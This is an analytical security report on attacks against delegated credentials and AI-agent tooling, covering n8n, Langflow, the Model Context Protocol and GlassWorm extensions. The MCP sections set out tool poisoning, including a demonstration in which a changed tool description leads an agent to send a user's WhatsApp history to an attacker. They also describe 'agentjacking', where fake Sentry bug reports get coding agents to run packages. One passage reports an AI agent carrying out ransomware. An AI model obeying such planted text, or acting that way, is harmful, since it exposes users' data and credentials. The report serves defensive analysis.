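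The delegation went wrong in different ways. Companies connected Drift to Salesforce on purpose, and the chatbot needed some access to do its job. But it probably did not need to export the full text of every support case, which the stolen credential allowed at Cloudflare. Cloudflare has since recommended that companies give outside applications the minimum access they need and avoid using administrator accounts for suppliers. At Vercel, one employee gave a consumer product broad access to a company account. Requiring administrator approval for new apps could have stopped that before any token existed.

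AI may still have contributed indirectly. An agent that works across someone's email, documents and calendar is more useful with more access, so its users have a reason to click "Allow All" that users of a simpler app don't have. The Vercel case fits this explanation, but it involves only one employee's choice, and people were giving apps too much access long before AI agents existed.

### Did AI speed up the attack on Vercel?

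Rauch wrote on X on 19 April that he strongly suspected the attackers were "significantly accelerated by AI", because they had moved surprisingly fast and understood Vercel in depth. In its bulletin, Vercel makes the same two observations but concludes only that the attacker was highly sophisticated. The bulletin doesn't mention AI-assisted attackers, even in the version updated when Vercel closed the incident in October.

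Vercel has not published the timing of the attacker's requests, so outsiders can't check how fast the attacker moved. About two months passed between the infection at Context.ai and the disclosure, so the attack as a whole was not especially fast. Rauch may have been thinking of a much shorter period inside Vercel's systems. High speed there would be weak evidence of AI, because ordinary scripts are fast too. The Drift attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes with Salesforce's standard bulk export function, and left traces of common Python tools.

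The attacker's knowledge of Vercel also has simpler explanations. Trend Micro points out that the employee's Google account would have given the attacker access to email and internal documents. The attacker could also have learned a good deal about the platform by using it as a customer.

Trend Micro suggests more specific signs. An attacker using a language model might write queries with Vercel's own terms and naming conventions without first exploring the system, or might recover from errors and rate limits more smoothly than a fixed script would. According to Rauch, Vercel and its investigators went through nearly a petabyte of logs, so they could have seen patterns like these, but they haven't published any.

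Rauch's suspicion is still plausible. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported in November that hackers were using AI-assisted tools to automate their attacks. That makes it more believable that Vercel's attacker did the same in the spring, but the public evidence about Vercel would fit a skilled person with good scripts about equally well. Even if the attacker used AI, it would explain only how quickly they worked once they were inside. They got in with a token that an employee had authorised and Context.ai had failed to protect.

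## No-code automation: attacks on n8n

Drift's servers held tokens from hundreds of companies, mostly for the same few services. An automation platform moves data between services, so it holds credentials for many different ones, often all belonging to one company.

No-code automation platforms, such as the popular n8n, Zapier and Make, let people automate work by connecting blocks on a screen instead of writing a program. n8n calls the blocks nodes, and a chain of nodes a workflow. Many nodes are connectors for a particular service, such as Salesforce or Slack, and others run code or send data to an AI model. *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes a typical workflow for a sales team. When a potential customer fills in a web form, n8n looks up more details, tidies the phone number and writes a record to Salesforce. If the lookup fails, it opens a support ticket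 and alerts the team on Slack. Another workflow takes figures from a database every day and emails a finance report.

These workflows run without anyone there to log in, so n8n stores a password, API key or OAuth token for each service they use. It encrypts these credentials on disk but also keeps the encryption key, because it has to decrypt them whenever a workflow needs them. An attacker who controls the server can therefore read the stored credentials, although copying the database alone isn't enough. Companies can run n8n on their own servers or use n8n's cloud service.

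### Critical flaws in the server

On 7 January 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in n8n with a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) explains how the flaw let someone without an account become an administrator.

n8n workflows can start with a web form, for example one where job applicants upload a CV. n8n did not check that a submission really contained an upload, so a stranger could make the server process one of its own files instead. What the stranger could learn from this depended on the rest of the workflow. In Attias's demonstration, the form fed a company knowledge base with a chat window, and Attias simply asked the chat about the file. The files on the server included the user records and the secret that n8n uses to sign login sessions. With these, Attias created an administrator's session without a password, and an administrator can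 run commands on the server.

n8n's *Security Advisory* makes the flaw sound less dangerous. It states that an attacker needed an active workflow that began with a form and ended by returning a file, and that the attack was possible only "under specific limited conditions". n8n later corrected the advisory, after finding that forms without an upload field were vulnerable too.

Attias estimated that 100,000 servers were vulnerable, while Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 26,512 exposed hosts. Neither figure shows how many had a suitable form, so the number an attacker could have taken over is unknown and presumably lower.

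Other flaws required an account on the server. Tokarev and Itach, also at Cyera, found one with a score of 9.9 in the node that runs users' Python code. n8n had blocked a list of dangerous functions but left other ways to do the same things. An employee with an ordinary account could therefore run commands as n8n itself, edit its database and become an administrator. Ordinary users normally see only their own credentials, but an administrator can use everyone's. Tokarev and Itach argue that blocklists are bound to fail because an attacker needs only one dangerous route that the defender missed. They recommend running users' code in a separate process that doesn't have n8n's privileges.

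Another 9.9 flaw, CVE-2025-68613, was in how n8n evaluates the formulas that users write in workflows. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026. In *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry*, Baines argues that CISA should also have listed the Cyera form flaw. Defenders may give CVE-2025-68613 low priority because it requires a login, but an attacker can use the form flaw to get around the login. Baines's company, VulnCheck, had put the form flaw on its own list of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 January, two days after Cyera published it.

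Baines also cites reports that link exploitation of CVE-2025-68613 to MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group. The group was scanning for many flaws at once, and Baines doubts that it had valid logins for all the n8n servers it found. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that MuddyWater combined the two flaws. The other evidence of exploitation comes largely from decoy servers, which researchers put online to attract attacks. Decoys show that attackers tried the flaws, and how often, but not how many companies lost credentials, and Baines doesn't name any victims.

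An attacker who took over an n8n server could use the permissions of every employee who had connected an account to it. The connected services would receive valid requests, which would come from the usual address if the attacker sent them through n8n. The clearest signs of the attack should be on the n8n server, such as form submissions in an unexpected format, an administrator's session with no login before it, or a new workflow that runs commands.

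### Leaked API keys

Some attackers could use leaked n8n API keys, which let a program manage workflows, instead of exploiting a flaw. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian searched public code on GitHub and found 4,576 of these keys for 1,255 servers (The Hacker News, 2026). Of the 896 servers Valadon could reach, 321 accepted at least one leaked key.

Since February 2025, n8n has made new keys expire after 30 days by default, but many of the leaked keys had no expiry date. Some had leaked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can save commands that a user has approved in a settings file. Some of these commands contained an n8n key, and users published the file along with their code.

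Valadon tested what an attacker could do with such a key on an n8n server built for the purpose. The key did not reveal the stored OpenAI credential, but it let Valadon create a workflow that used the credential to send prompts to OpenAI at the owner's expense. Another workflow made n8n send the credential itself to an outside server.

The first of these attacks resembles steering an AI agent, because the credential stays where it is and n8n makes the requests. Unlike a language model, n8n carries out a workflow exactly as written. OpenAI's logs would show the expected key and server. n8n's records may not help much either, because deleting the workflow also removed its execution history from the interface. A company would have to find the attack in logs kept outside n8n, such as a record of requests to n8n's API.

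### Add-ons that collected tokens

Anyone can write an add-on for n8n, called a community node, and publish it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In January 2026, Raj and Plate (2026) of Endor Labs, a software security company, reported in *n8mare on auth street* that attackers had published several malicious community nodes.

One package was presented as a Google Ads connector for n8n. After installation, it appeared in the n8n editor alongside the genuine nodes and prompted the user for Google credentials, as a real connector would. n8n encrypted and stored the credentials correctly. When the workflow ran, n8n decrypted them and passed them to the node, which sent them to the attacker's server.

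The stolen data included a refresh token and the matching client secret, so the attacker could keep getting new access tokens for the victim's advertising account until someone revoked the grant.

The node could have taken much more. Raj and Plate found that n8n does not isolate community nodes and gives them the same access it has itself, so they can read files on the server and contact any outside address. A user who installs a node for one advertising account is therefore trusting its author with the whole server.

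Raj and Plate list nine malicious packages. The six with known figures had about 8,800 weekly downloads in total, but this is a poor guide to the number of victims, because automated systems also download packages and a download does not mean that anyone entered a credential. The researchers identified most of the packages on 9 January. The date of the first token theft is not public. The packages were fairly easy to recognise as suspicious. Most had names made of random letters, and the Google Ads one had no proper description and 32 versions published in a short time. Its author had also left in files from which Raj and Plate could reconstruct the original source code.

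The npm registry removed or replaced most of the packages, but one was still available on 13 January. OffSeq (2026), a threat-intelligence service, listed another malicious n8n package in late September. Removing a package from npm prevents new installations but does not uninstall the node from servers that already have it or cancel the tokens it has sent out. Each victim therefore also has to revoke access at Google.

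The theft would look like a normal run of the user's own workflow in n8n's execution history. The server's network traffic would show an extra connection to an address unrelated to Google, and Raj and Plate recommend monitoring for this. Google's logs might later show requests from an unfamiliar address. Companies that host n8n themselves can also turn off community nodes, as The Hacker News (2026) advised.

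### Phishing from n8n's own domain

Attackers have also opened ordinary accounts on n8n's cloud service and used them against people who may never have heard of it. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, traced this abuse from October 2025 to March 2026.

Each cloud account gets its own web address under n8n's domain. A workflow can have a webhook, an address that starts the workflow when it receives a request and can return a web page. The attackers put webhook links in emails disguised as invitations to a shared Microsoft OneDrive folder. The link opened a page with a CAPTCHA and then a download button. The file came from another server, but in the browser it appeared to come from n8n. It installed an altered version of a legitimate remote-management program, which gave the attackers lasting access. Other emails contained an invisible image with a webhook address, which let the sender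 see who had opened the message.

Talos found that the volume of emails with n8n webhook links was about 686% higher in March 2026 than in January 2025. It attributes only part of the increase to abuse, and n8n's growing popularity may explain some of the rest.

These attackers got in by relying on the good reputation of n8n's domain, which email filters and network rules may allow because many businesses use the service. They didn't use anyone's delegated permission, so a victim has no token to revoke. Only n8n can close the account behind the link, and Talos doesn't report what happened to the accounts.

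The victim's network log would show an employee's computer connecting to n8n's cloud domain. This stands out in a company that doesn't use n8n but could easily be normal work in one that does. Talos advises against blocking the whole domain, which would interrupt legitimate workflows. It recommends an alert when a computer contacts the service outside the company's approved workflows. The remote-management program could trigger a later alert if the company doesn't normally use it.

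### Langflow and the Flodrix botnet

Langflow is a visual tool for building AI applications, including agents, and its servers can hold credentials much as n8n's do. A flaw that became public in early April 2025 let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. The Hacker News' *New Flodrix Botnet Variant* (2025) rates its severity at 9.8. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in early May, according to SecurityWeek's *Recent Langflow Vulnerability Exploited by Flodrix Botnet*. In June, the security company Trend Micro reported that attackers were using the flaw to install the Flodrix botnet.

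The attackers collected information about each server and then ran a script that downloaded Flodrix. SC Media's *Flodrix botnet deployed via Langflow security issue* describes the malware as based on an older family called LeetHozer. Flodrix contacts its command and control server directly or through Tor, a network that hides where traffic is going, and can flood a target with traffic to knock it offline.

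The botnet doesn't need an AI application or its credentials. A home router would have served the same purpose, though a server usually has more computing power and a faster connection. An infected Langflow server would show the kinds of signals used to detect botnets, such as an unfamiliar program, connections to the control server and perhaps bursts of attack traffic. The owner could end the botnet's control by removing the malware and updating Langflow, without revoking any tokens. Replacing any credentials on the server would still be wise, because the attackers were able to run code there.

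n8n servers have attracted the same sort of attack. Lefton (2026), in *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform*, reports that a botnet called Zerobot tried to exploit CVE-2025-68613 on decoy servers run by the internet company Akamai, starting in mid-January 2026. It used largely the same method against n8n as against a model of Tenda router. In the attempt that Lefton describes, the request asked n8n to run a workflow whose only step was to download and start the malware. Lefton considers n8n a more worrying target than a router, because an attacker could move from it into a company's other systems. So the platform doesn't determine which kind of attack takes place. An n8n server can be a source of stolen permissions for one attacker and just another machine for the next.

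Attackers have kept exploiting Langflow. In July 2026, *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (Riley, 2026) reported that an AI agent had broken in through Langflow to carry out a ransomware attack. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) described attacks on a newer flaw in September. Later that month, attackers exploiting Langflow and the web framework Rails were also probing for credentials, according to *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026).

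### Self-hosted and vendor-hosted platforms

n8n released the fix for the form flaw on 18 November 2025, nine days after Cyera reported it, but didn't announce how serious the flaw was until January. It explained that it wanted to give customers time to update and reduce the risk of widespread attacks. This helped anyone who installed updates routinely. A self-hosting company that was slower to update had no particular reason to hurry for seven weeks, and then about two days before attacks began.

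n8n upgraded all the affected cloud servers itself. This isn't a general guarantee, though. When a user asked on n8n's forum whether cloud customers always get security fixes automatically, the reply was that they usually need to update themselves. The cloud service has also had serious flaws of its own. BeyondMachines' *Another critical RCE flaw reported in n8n automation platform* describes a different flaw, also scored 10.0, that affected both cloud and self-hosted servers.

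Many self-hosted servers stayed vulnerable for months. For CVE-2025-68613, SC Media reports that Censys found more than 100,000 potentially vulnerable servers in December and ShadowServer counted 24,607 on 5 February. VulnCheck still found over 14,000 in March. These organisations count in different ways, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

A company that hosts n8n itself can collect more evidence for investigating an attack, because it can record all traffic to and from the server and keep those records where an n8n administrator can't delete them. It can also take the server off the public internet. A cloud customer generally depends on the vendor for such records, but the vendor can compare activity across many customers and might notice an attacker that each of them would miss.

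Neither arrangement protects a company that publishes its own key. About 30% of the 321 servers that accepted leaked keys were on n8n's cloud or similar managed services. Valadon tried to warn three hosting providers and four companies. One provider and three of the companies never replied. The fourth company immediately revoked its key and paid a $1,200 reward.

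## The Model Context Protocol: poisoned tools and poisoned data

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, gives AI agents a common way to find out which tools are available and to call them. The agent chooses which tools to call and in what order, whereas a person sets the order of the connectors in an n8n workflow beforehand. A developer who writes one MCP program for a calendar can offer it to any agent that supports the protocol. On 28 July 2026, the maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol blog that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. That figure includes downloads by automated builds, so it isn't a count of users.

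An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the protocol. It can run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet. Its author may be the company whose service it connects to, a volunteer or a stranger.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The agent's application includes an MCP client, which exchanges messages with each server. The specification's section on this exchange, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather service as its example.

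1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with a name (get_weather), a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and the inputs it expects, here a city or zip code.
2. The client puts this list into the model's context, alongside the user's request.
3. The model decides that the request calls for the weather tool and fills in "New York".
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs its own code and returns a result.
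5. The client adds the result to the context, and the model uses it to answer the user or choose another tool.

The user has to trust the server's author to write an honest description and run honest code. If the server reads email or bug reports, the user is also exposed to whoever wrote them, because their text enters the context at step 5. A hostile description or result can therefore act as an indirect prompt injection.

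The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the client show the inputs before sending them. In such documents, "MUST" marks a rule and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers can depart from. Human approval has been a "SHOULD" since the first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024).

A server can also label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive, and a client might use the label to decide whether to ask the user before running a tool. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers point out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Clients must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers add that, in practice, most clients trust any installed server.

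That relies heavily on a decision the user makes once, and sometimes a planted file registers the server without the user choosing it. The server can also change what it offers later. The specification allows this and recommends that servers notify clients that have asked to be told of changes, but a malicious server can send no notice.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

*MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for an attack that hides instructions to the model in a tool's description, which the user may never see. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, illustrates the attack with a tool that adds two numbers but also has a text input. The tool's description tells the model to read a private file and put the contents in that input. The tool's author then receives the file's contents,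 while the user still gets the correct sum.

In that example, the agent has to call the malicious tool. Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack that works even if the agent never calls it. The agent was connected to two servers, a trusted one that gave it access to WhatsApp and an untrusted one that offered a random fact of the day. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes the sequence. The untrusted server presented a harmless tool at first and later changed the tool's description. The new description contained instructions for the agent to send the user's conversations to the attacker's phone number using the trusted server's WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the message history through that tool, which the user had already approved.

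This worked because the client put both servers' descriptions into the same context, and nothing in MCP limits a description to its own tool. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the attack, since the agent could read the messages just as the user could. The WhatsApp server received a valid request to send a message and had no way to detect that the other server's description had prompted it.

Invariant Labs released code so that others could reproduce the attack but gave no success rate, so it's unclear how often the attack would work. There were no known victims. Neither WhatsApp nor the server that connected to it had a bug to fix. The published accounts include no response from Meta, WhatsApp's owner.

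SmarterArticles concludes that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant. That seems right for the approval a user gives when installing a server, but too strong for clients that also ask before each call. A client that showed the complete inputs would have displayed an unfamiliar phone number and a suspiciously long message, though someone who approves dozens of calls a day may well not read them.

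Clients could also keep a copy of each description the user approved and ask for approval again if it changes. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends companies do something similar with a central registry that pins tool definitions and detects later changes. Checking for changes would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it wouldn't help against a description that was malicious from the start, unless someone reviewed it before approval.

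The maintainers accept that the danger depends on the combination of tools an agent has. In their March 2026 post, they use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The WhatsApp server supplied both the private data and the outside communication, and the fact-of-the-day server supplied the untrusted content. Dhamsania cites a test by Palo Alto Networks in which attacks on an agent with five connected servers succeeded 78.3% of the time. The figure comes through another security vendor's blog, without details of the attack or the model, so it can't show how much each additional server adds to the risk.

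### postmark-mcp

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a malicious MCP server that people were using, and called it the first of its kind. Postmark, a service that companies use to send automated email such as receipts and password resets, had published the code of an MCP server on GitHub. Someone unconnected to the company copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

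The first fifteen versions did what users expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that blind-copied the attacker's address on every email the agent sent.

This attack worked every time because it did not depend on manipulating the model. The agent called the server to send the email its user had asked for, to the right recipient, and the server's code then added the extra copy. A client that checked tool descriptions for changes would not have caught it. Like the malicious n8n nodes, the package misused a credential that users had given it.

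Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that a fifth were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations, and estimated that these exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Only the downloads were measured, and as with the n8n nodes, they are a poor guide to the number of victims.

Koi's automated analysis flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions. Koi discovered this about a week after the malicious release, compared with five months at Salesloft. The package's author deleted it from npm after Koi got in touch, but existing installations remained in place. Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and told users to uninstall it, check their email logs and replace any credentials they had sent by email. The unwanted copies went out through the victims' own Postmark accounts, so the additional recipient should appear in those logs.

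### Agentjacking

An attacker can deliver hostile text through a genuine MCP server without controlling any server. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) demonstrates this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, calls the attack agentjacking.

Websites often send error reports to Sentry directly from visitors' browsers. The key that allows this is therefore visible by design in the website's code, and anyone can use it to submit reports but not to read them. Tenet submitted false reports containing text that looked like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched one of the false reports through Sentry's MCP server, treated the advice as genuine and ran a software package that Tenet had prepared.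 The package was harmless, but a malicious one would have run with the developer's privileges and could have collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials from the machine.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept such a report. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time in tests on popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the package even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

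The 2,388 organisations could receive a false report, but many of them may not have a coding agent that reads Sentry. The 85% applies to agents that did read a false report. Tenet also refers to more than 100 agents that acted on false errors. Its own post says this happened in "controlled testing", with confirmed cases at real organisations, while Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the package. Even on the more cautious reading, the attack worked outside Tenet's own computers. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New "Agentjacking" Attack* leaves open whether criminals have used it.

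Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged it and added a filter for one specific string, but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". The filter will stop very little, because an attacker can reword the text.

Sentry's larger argument is reasonable. An error report has to contain whatever the failing program produced, which outsiders can influence, and Sentry can't tell which sentences a coding agent will mistake for instructions. It could still make its own advice harder to imitate, for example by having its MCP server strip the formatting from reported text and return Sentry's advice in a separate field. The agent might follow instructions in the reported text anyway, so most of the responsibility falls on the companies that make coding agents and those that decide what the agents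 may run.

Tenet claims that its attack is "invisible to every security control" because each step is something the developer or the agent has permission to do. The claim is plausible for products that look for known malware or stolen logins. But an agent that downloads an unfamiliar package while investigating a bug leaves a trace on the developer's machine, and a company could require approval for new packages or run the agent where it can't reach any credentials. Tenet has a commercial interest in the view that only monitoring the agent will help, although it also released a free tool that hardens Claude Code and Cursor against such instructions.

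### Six gaps in authorisation

Otsuka and colleagues list six weaknesses in how MCP handles authorisation.

- An agent that has logged in to a server can use every tool there, because the individual tools don't check credentials separately.
- The tools share the server's permissions, so a harmless-looking request can lead one of them to do something sensitive. This is the confused deputy again.
- One server holds the permissions for all its tools, and whoever compromises it gets all of them.
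- Records of tool calls are scattered across separate logs, with nothing to connect a user's request to the calls that followed.
- The agent learns about tools it doesn't need, which gives hostile text in its context more to work with.
- A tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy that justified it.

The last gap is the most relevant to the WhatsApp demonstration. If every request to send a message had to refer to something the user had agreed to, the WhatsApp server would have had a basis for rejecting the request. Nobody has a good way to produce such a reference, though, because users usually give consent in an ordinary sentence, and somebody would have to decide which actions it covers.

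Closing all six gaps would have done little about the other attacks. The postmark-mcp server needed only permission to send email, which it had. In Tenet's attack, the agent used Sentry's server only to read error reports, as the developer had asked. The agent then ran the package with a command on the developer's computer, where MCP's authorisation rules don't apply.

Some of the gaps also depend on how developers build their servers. The July 2026 specification explicitly lets a server show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, which would avoid exposing unnecessary tools wherever developers use it. It also requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves the details to developers. In April, Otsuka and colleagues rated MCP a partial solution that leaves identity out of scope by design.

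### Authentication from 2024 to July 2026

MCP had no authorisation framework at launch, so developers decided for themselves whether and how a server would check who was calling it. Dhamsania traces the changes since then through the protocol's changelogs.

The March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of the standard behind the invoice app described earlier. (Otsuka and colleagues date this to January 2026, ten months after the date in the changelogs.) Among other things, the framework requires a check that the app redeeming an authorization code is the one that started the login. Without this check, someone who intercepted the code might be able to exchange it for a token.

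When one client uses many servers, a malicious server could try to obtain a token meant for another service and use it there. In June 2025, the protocol's maintainers addressed this by requiring clients to name the server they wanted a token for, so that a token for a weather service, for example, would not work at a bank.

The November 2025 revision let clients ask for additional scopes when a task needed them, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog. An agent could start with read access and request permission to send email only if the user asked it to send one. The revision also recommended that clients use a web address as their ID, where an authorization server can find a description of the client, instead of registering automatically with each server and receiving a new ID every time. The July 2026 revision deprecated automatic registration, but it will keep working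 for now.

The July revision also addresses the mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server gets a client to confuse it with an honest one. The client then sends the attacker a code that the honest server issued. To prevent this, an authorization server can include its identity in its response, and the client must compare that identity with the server it meant to use before redeeming the code. Clients also must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another.

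The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) only recommends that authorization servers include their identity in responses, and clients have to check it only if it is there. The hole therefore stays open wherever an honest server leaves its identity out, although the maintainers' announcement describes the identity check as closing the hole. The maintainers expect a future version to make clients reject responses without an identity.

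Descope, a company that sells identity software, says authorisation "remains mostly the same" in the new version, with additions that formalise what mature systems already did. That fits the changelog. The additions usefully protect tokens and login codes against theft and misuse by the wrong server, but the WhatsApp demonstration, the postmark-mcp attack and agentjacking didn't require stealing a token.

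A new specification also doesn't update servers that people have already installed. Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably still rely on assumptions that have since been dropped from the protocol. A scan by Censys in late April 2026 found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet. Some presumably require a login, but the protocol makes this optional.

### Does the new version leave more to developers?

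Before July 2026, a client and a remote server could open a session, and each later request carried the session's ID. The new version of the protocol has no sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request, which makes large services much easier to run. If a server needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it gives the model a handle, a short string that the model includes in its next call.

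Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". Kale is most worried about handles. A session ID was in the technical part of the request, but a handle is in the conversation, where hostile text in a support ticket or a tool's result might get the agent to reveal the handle or use one the attacker supplied.

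The maintainers see the same visibility as an advantage. They write in their blog post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that a model can reason about handles, combine them across tools and pass them from one step to the next, none of which it could do with a hidden session.

The specification addresses Kale's objection by saying that a handle should be "a name, not a capability". The server should check on every call whether the caller may use that handle. With that check, someone who steals a basket number can't use it without logging in as its owner, and an attacker's own handle fails when the victim's agent presents it. On servers without a login, the handle is a credential, and the specification advises making it hard to guess and letting it expire.

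Kale's headline is accurate for servers that have no login or skip the check. It is unknown how many such servers there will be, but the advice on handles is explicitly guidance, so a developer can ignore it and still comply with the protocol. The check also can't stop hostile text from steering the agent to a different handle that belongs to the same user, because that user is authorized to use both.

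It's less clear that developers have lost protection they used to have. The protocol left authentication entirely to them at launch and has added rules in every revision since. The maintainers also removed a feature that let clients request a list of a server's long-running tasks, instead of asking developers to secure it, because they saw no safe way to limit the list to the right caller without sessions.

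Kale also criticises MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server send interactive web pages for the client to display. An attacker might store a malicious script through one of the server's tools, and the script would run when another user opened the page. The maintainers require clients to display these pages in a sandboxed frame, and any action a page requests goes through the same consent process as a tool call. Kale accepts that the sandbox limits the damage but notes that it is close to source code, terminals and other MCP servers. The warning seems fair, though the size of this new risk depends on how well each client builds the sandbox.

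Kale also complains that network security tools will miss these attacks, which is only partly right. The new version requires requests to remote servers to include the tool's name in a header, which a company's gateway can read to block unapproved tools. Servers must reject requests whose header and content don't match. A gateway could therefore stop an agent from using a messaging tool altogether. But the tool's name doesn't show whether the user or a stranger's text prompted the message, and calls to servers on the user's own computer don't pass through the gateway.

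The revision left tool descriptions as free text and human approval as a recommendation. In March 2026, the maintainers were considering five proposals for additional labels, some of which would help a client detect when an agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. They said that no label can guarantee that a tool won't send data out, and that anyone who needs that guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox.

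## Editor extensions and instruction files: GlassWorm and AGENTS.md

Editor extensions run on developers' own computers, as did the coding agents that Tenet steered with false bug reports. Extensions colour the code, check it for errors or connect the editor to other services, and developers rarely read their source before installing them. In October 2025, attackers began spreading malware called GlassWorm through such extensions. A year later, a security company found an attacker's instructions for a coding agent in a customer's Downloads folder.

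### What an extension can do

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is Microsoft's free code editor. According to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension has the same permissions as the editor. It can read and write files, make network requests, run other programs and change a project's settings. VS Code has no equivalent of OAuth scopes for extensions, so one that only changes the editor's colours can get the same access as one that manages cloud servers.

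Since version 1.97, VS Code has asked users to confirm that they trust a publisher when they first install one of its extensions. It doesn't ask about publishers whose extensions were already installed. An extension can also install others, either as a pack or as dependencies, and trusting its publisher means also trusting the publishers of those extensions.

After that, VS Code installs updates automatically by default, as Visual Studio Code's *Extension Marketplace* explains, so new code arrives without any further decision by the user. This gets security fixes to people quickly, but it also lets anyone who obtains a publishing token, the credential for uploading new versions, put code on the machines of everyone who uses the extension.

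A developer's machine is a valuable target because it holds credentials for many other systems. Developers download private source code from GitHub, publish packages on npm and often manage cloud servers. Their tools save tokens on the machine so that developers don't have to log in each time, and an extension can read many of the files that hold those tokens.

### The first wave of GlassWorm

Most of the GlassWorm extensions appeared on Open VSX, which SecurityWeek's *Open VSX Downplays Impact From GlassWorm Campaign* describes as an open-source alternative to Microsoft's marketplace. The non-profit Eclipse Foundation runs Open VSX, and many editors derived from VS Code get their extensions there.

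Earlier in October 2025, the security company Wiz reported that developers were accidentally leaving publishing tokens in public code repositories. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) confirms that a small number of Open VSX tokens leaked this way and that the attackers used some of them to publish malicious extensions, so they did not have to break into the registry.

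The attackers compromised seven extensions on 17 October. Koi Security, which had found the malicious Postmark server a month earlier, detected abnormal behaviour in one of them with its risk engine, according to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*. Koi published a warning the next day, so the dwell time was about a day counted from the malicious releases, though the attackers may have held the leaked tokens for longer. Koi's updated list names 13 extensions on Open VSX and one on Microsoft's marketplace.

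The attackers hid malicious code in Unicode characters that editors don't display, so a developer reading the source would see only blank space. Koi's claim that this "bypasses all code review" is fair for a person reading a screen, but a program can find the characters by checking their numeric codes. Koi's own engine detected the extension by its behaviour.

GlassWorm stole credentials for npm, GitHub, Git and Open VSX, and looked for 49 cryptocurrency wallet extensions so it could steal the funds in those wallets. It also gave the attackers hidden remote control of the computer and let them route other traffic through it. On Windows, it set itself to start whenever the user logged in, so removing the infected editor extension would not necessarily remove the malware.

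This makes GlassWorm partly an ordinary botnet, but cleaning an infected computer doesn't cancel the tokens that the malware stole from it.

GlassWorm's malware looked up the address of its command and control server in a transaction the attackers had recorded on Solana, a public blockchain. Defenders can often disrupt a botnet by blocking its server's address or getting the host to shut the server down. But nobody can delete the Solana transaction, and attackers who lose one server can record the address of another. A Google Calendar event served as a backup source for the address.

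Koi's conclusion that defenders can't take down this infrastructure holds only for the blockchain record. The servers it pointed to could be taken down, and Google could remove the calendar event. The lookup can also reveal the malware, since a code editor rarely needs to contact Solana unless its user develops Solana software.

### Was GlassWorm a worm?

A worm is malware that copies itself from one system to the next. Koi called GlassWorm the first worm to target VS Code extensions. According to Koi, an infected update steals publishing tokens from the developers it reaches, and the malware then automatically uses those tokens to infect the extensions and packages they maintain.

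The Eclipse Foundation rejected the description of GlassWorm as a worm. It agreed that the malware stole credentials that could extend the attackers' reach, but wrote that GlassWorm "did not autonomously propagate through systems or user machines". The malware was a worm if it used the stolen tokens to publish infected extensions by itself, but if the attackers collected the tokens and chose what to publish, it was a credential theft campaign that grew with each batch of stolen tokens.

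Koi's incident page lists automated spread as a step but gives no example of an infected machine publishing an extension on its own. The foundation's account therefore fits the public evidence better. The foundation has an interest in playing down an attack on its registry, but it should be able to see from its records how each malicious version arrived. A true worm could spread much faster, perhaps overnight, although developers would have to revoke the same tokens in either case.

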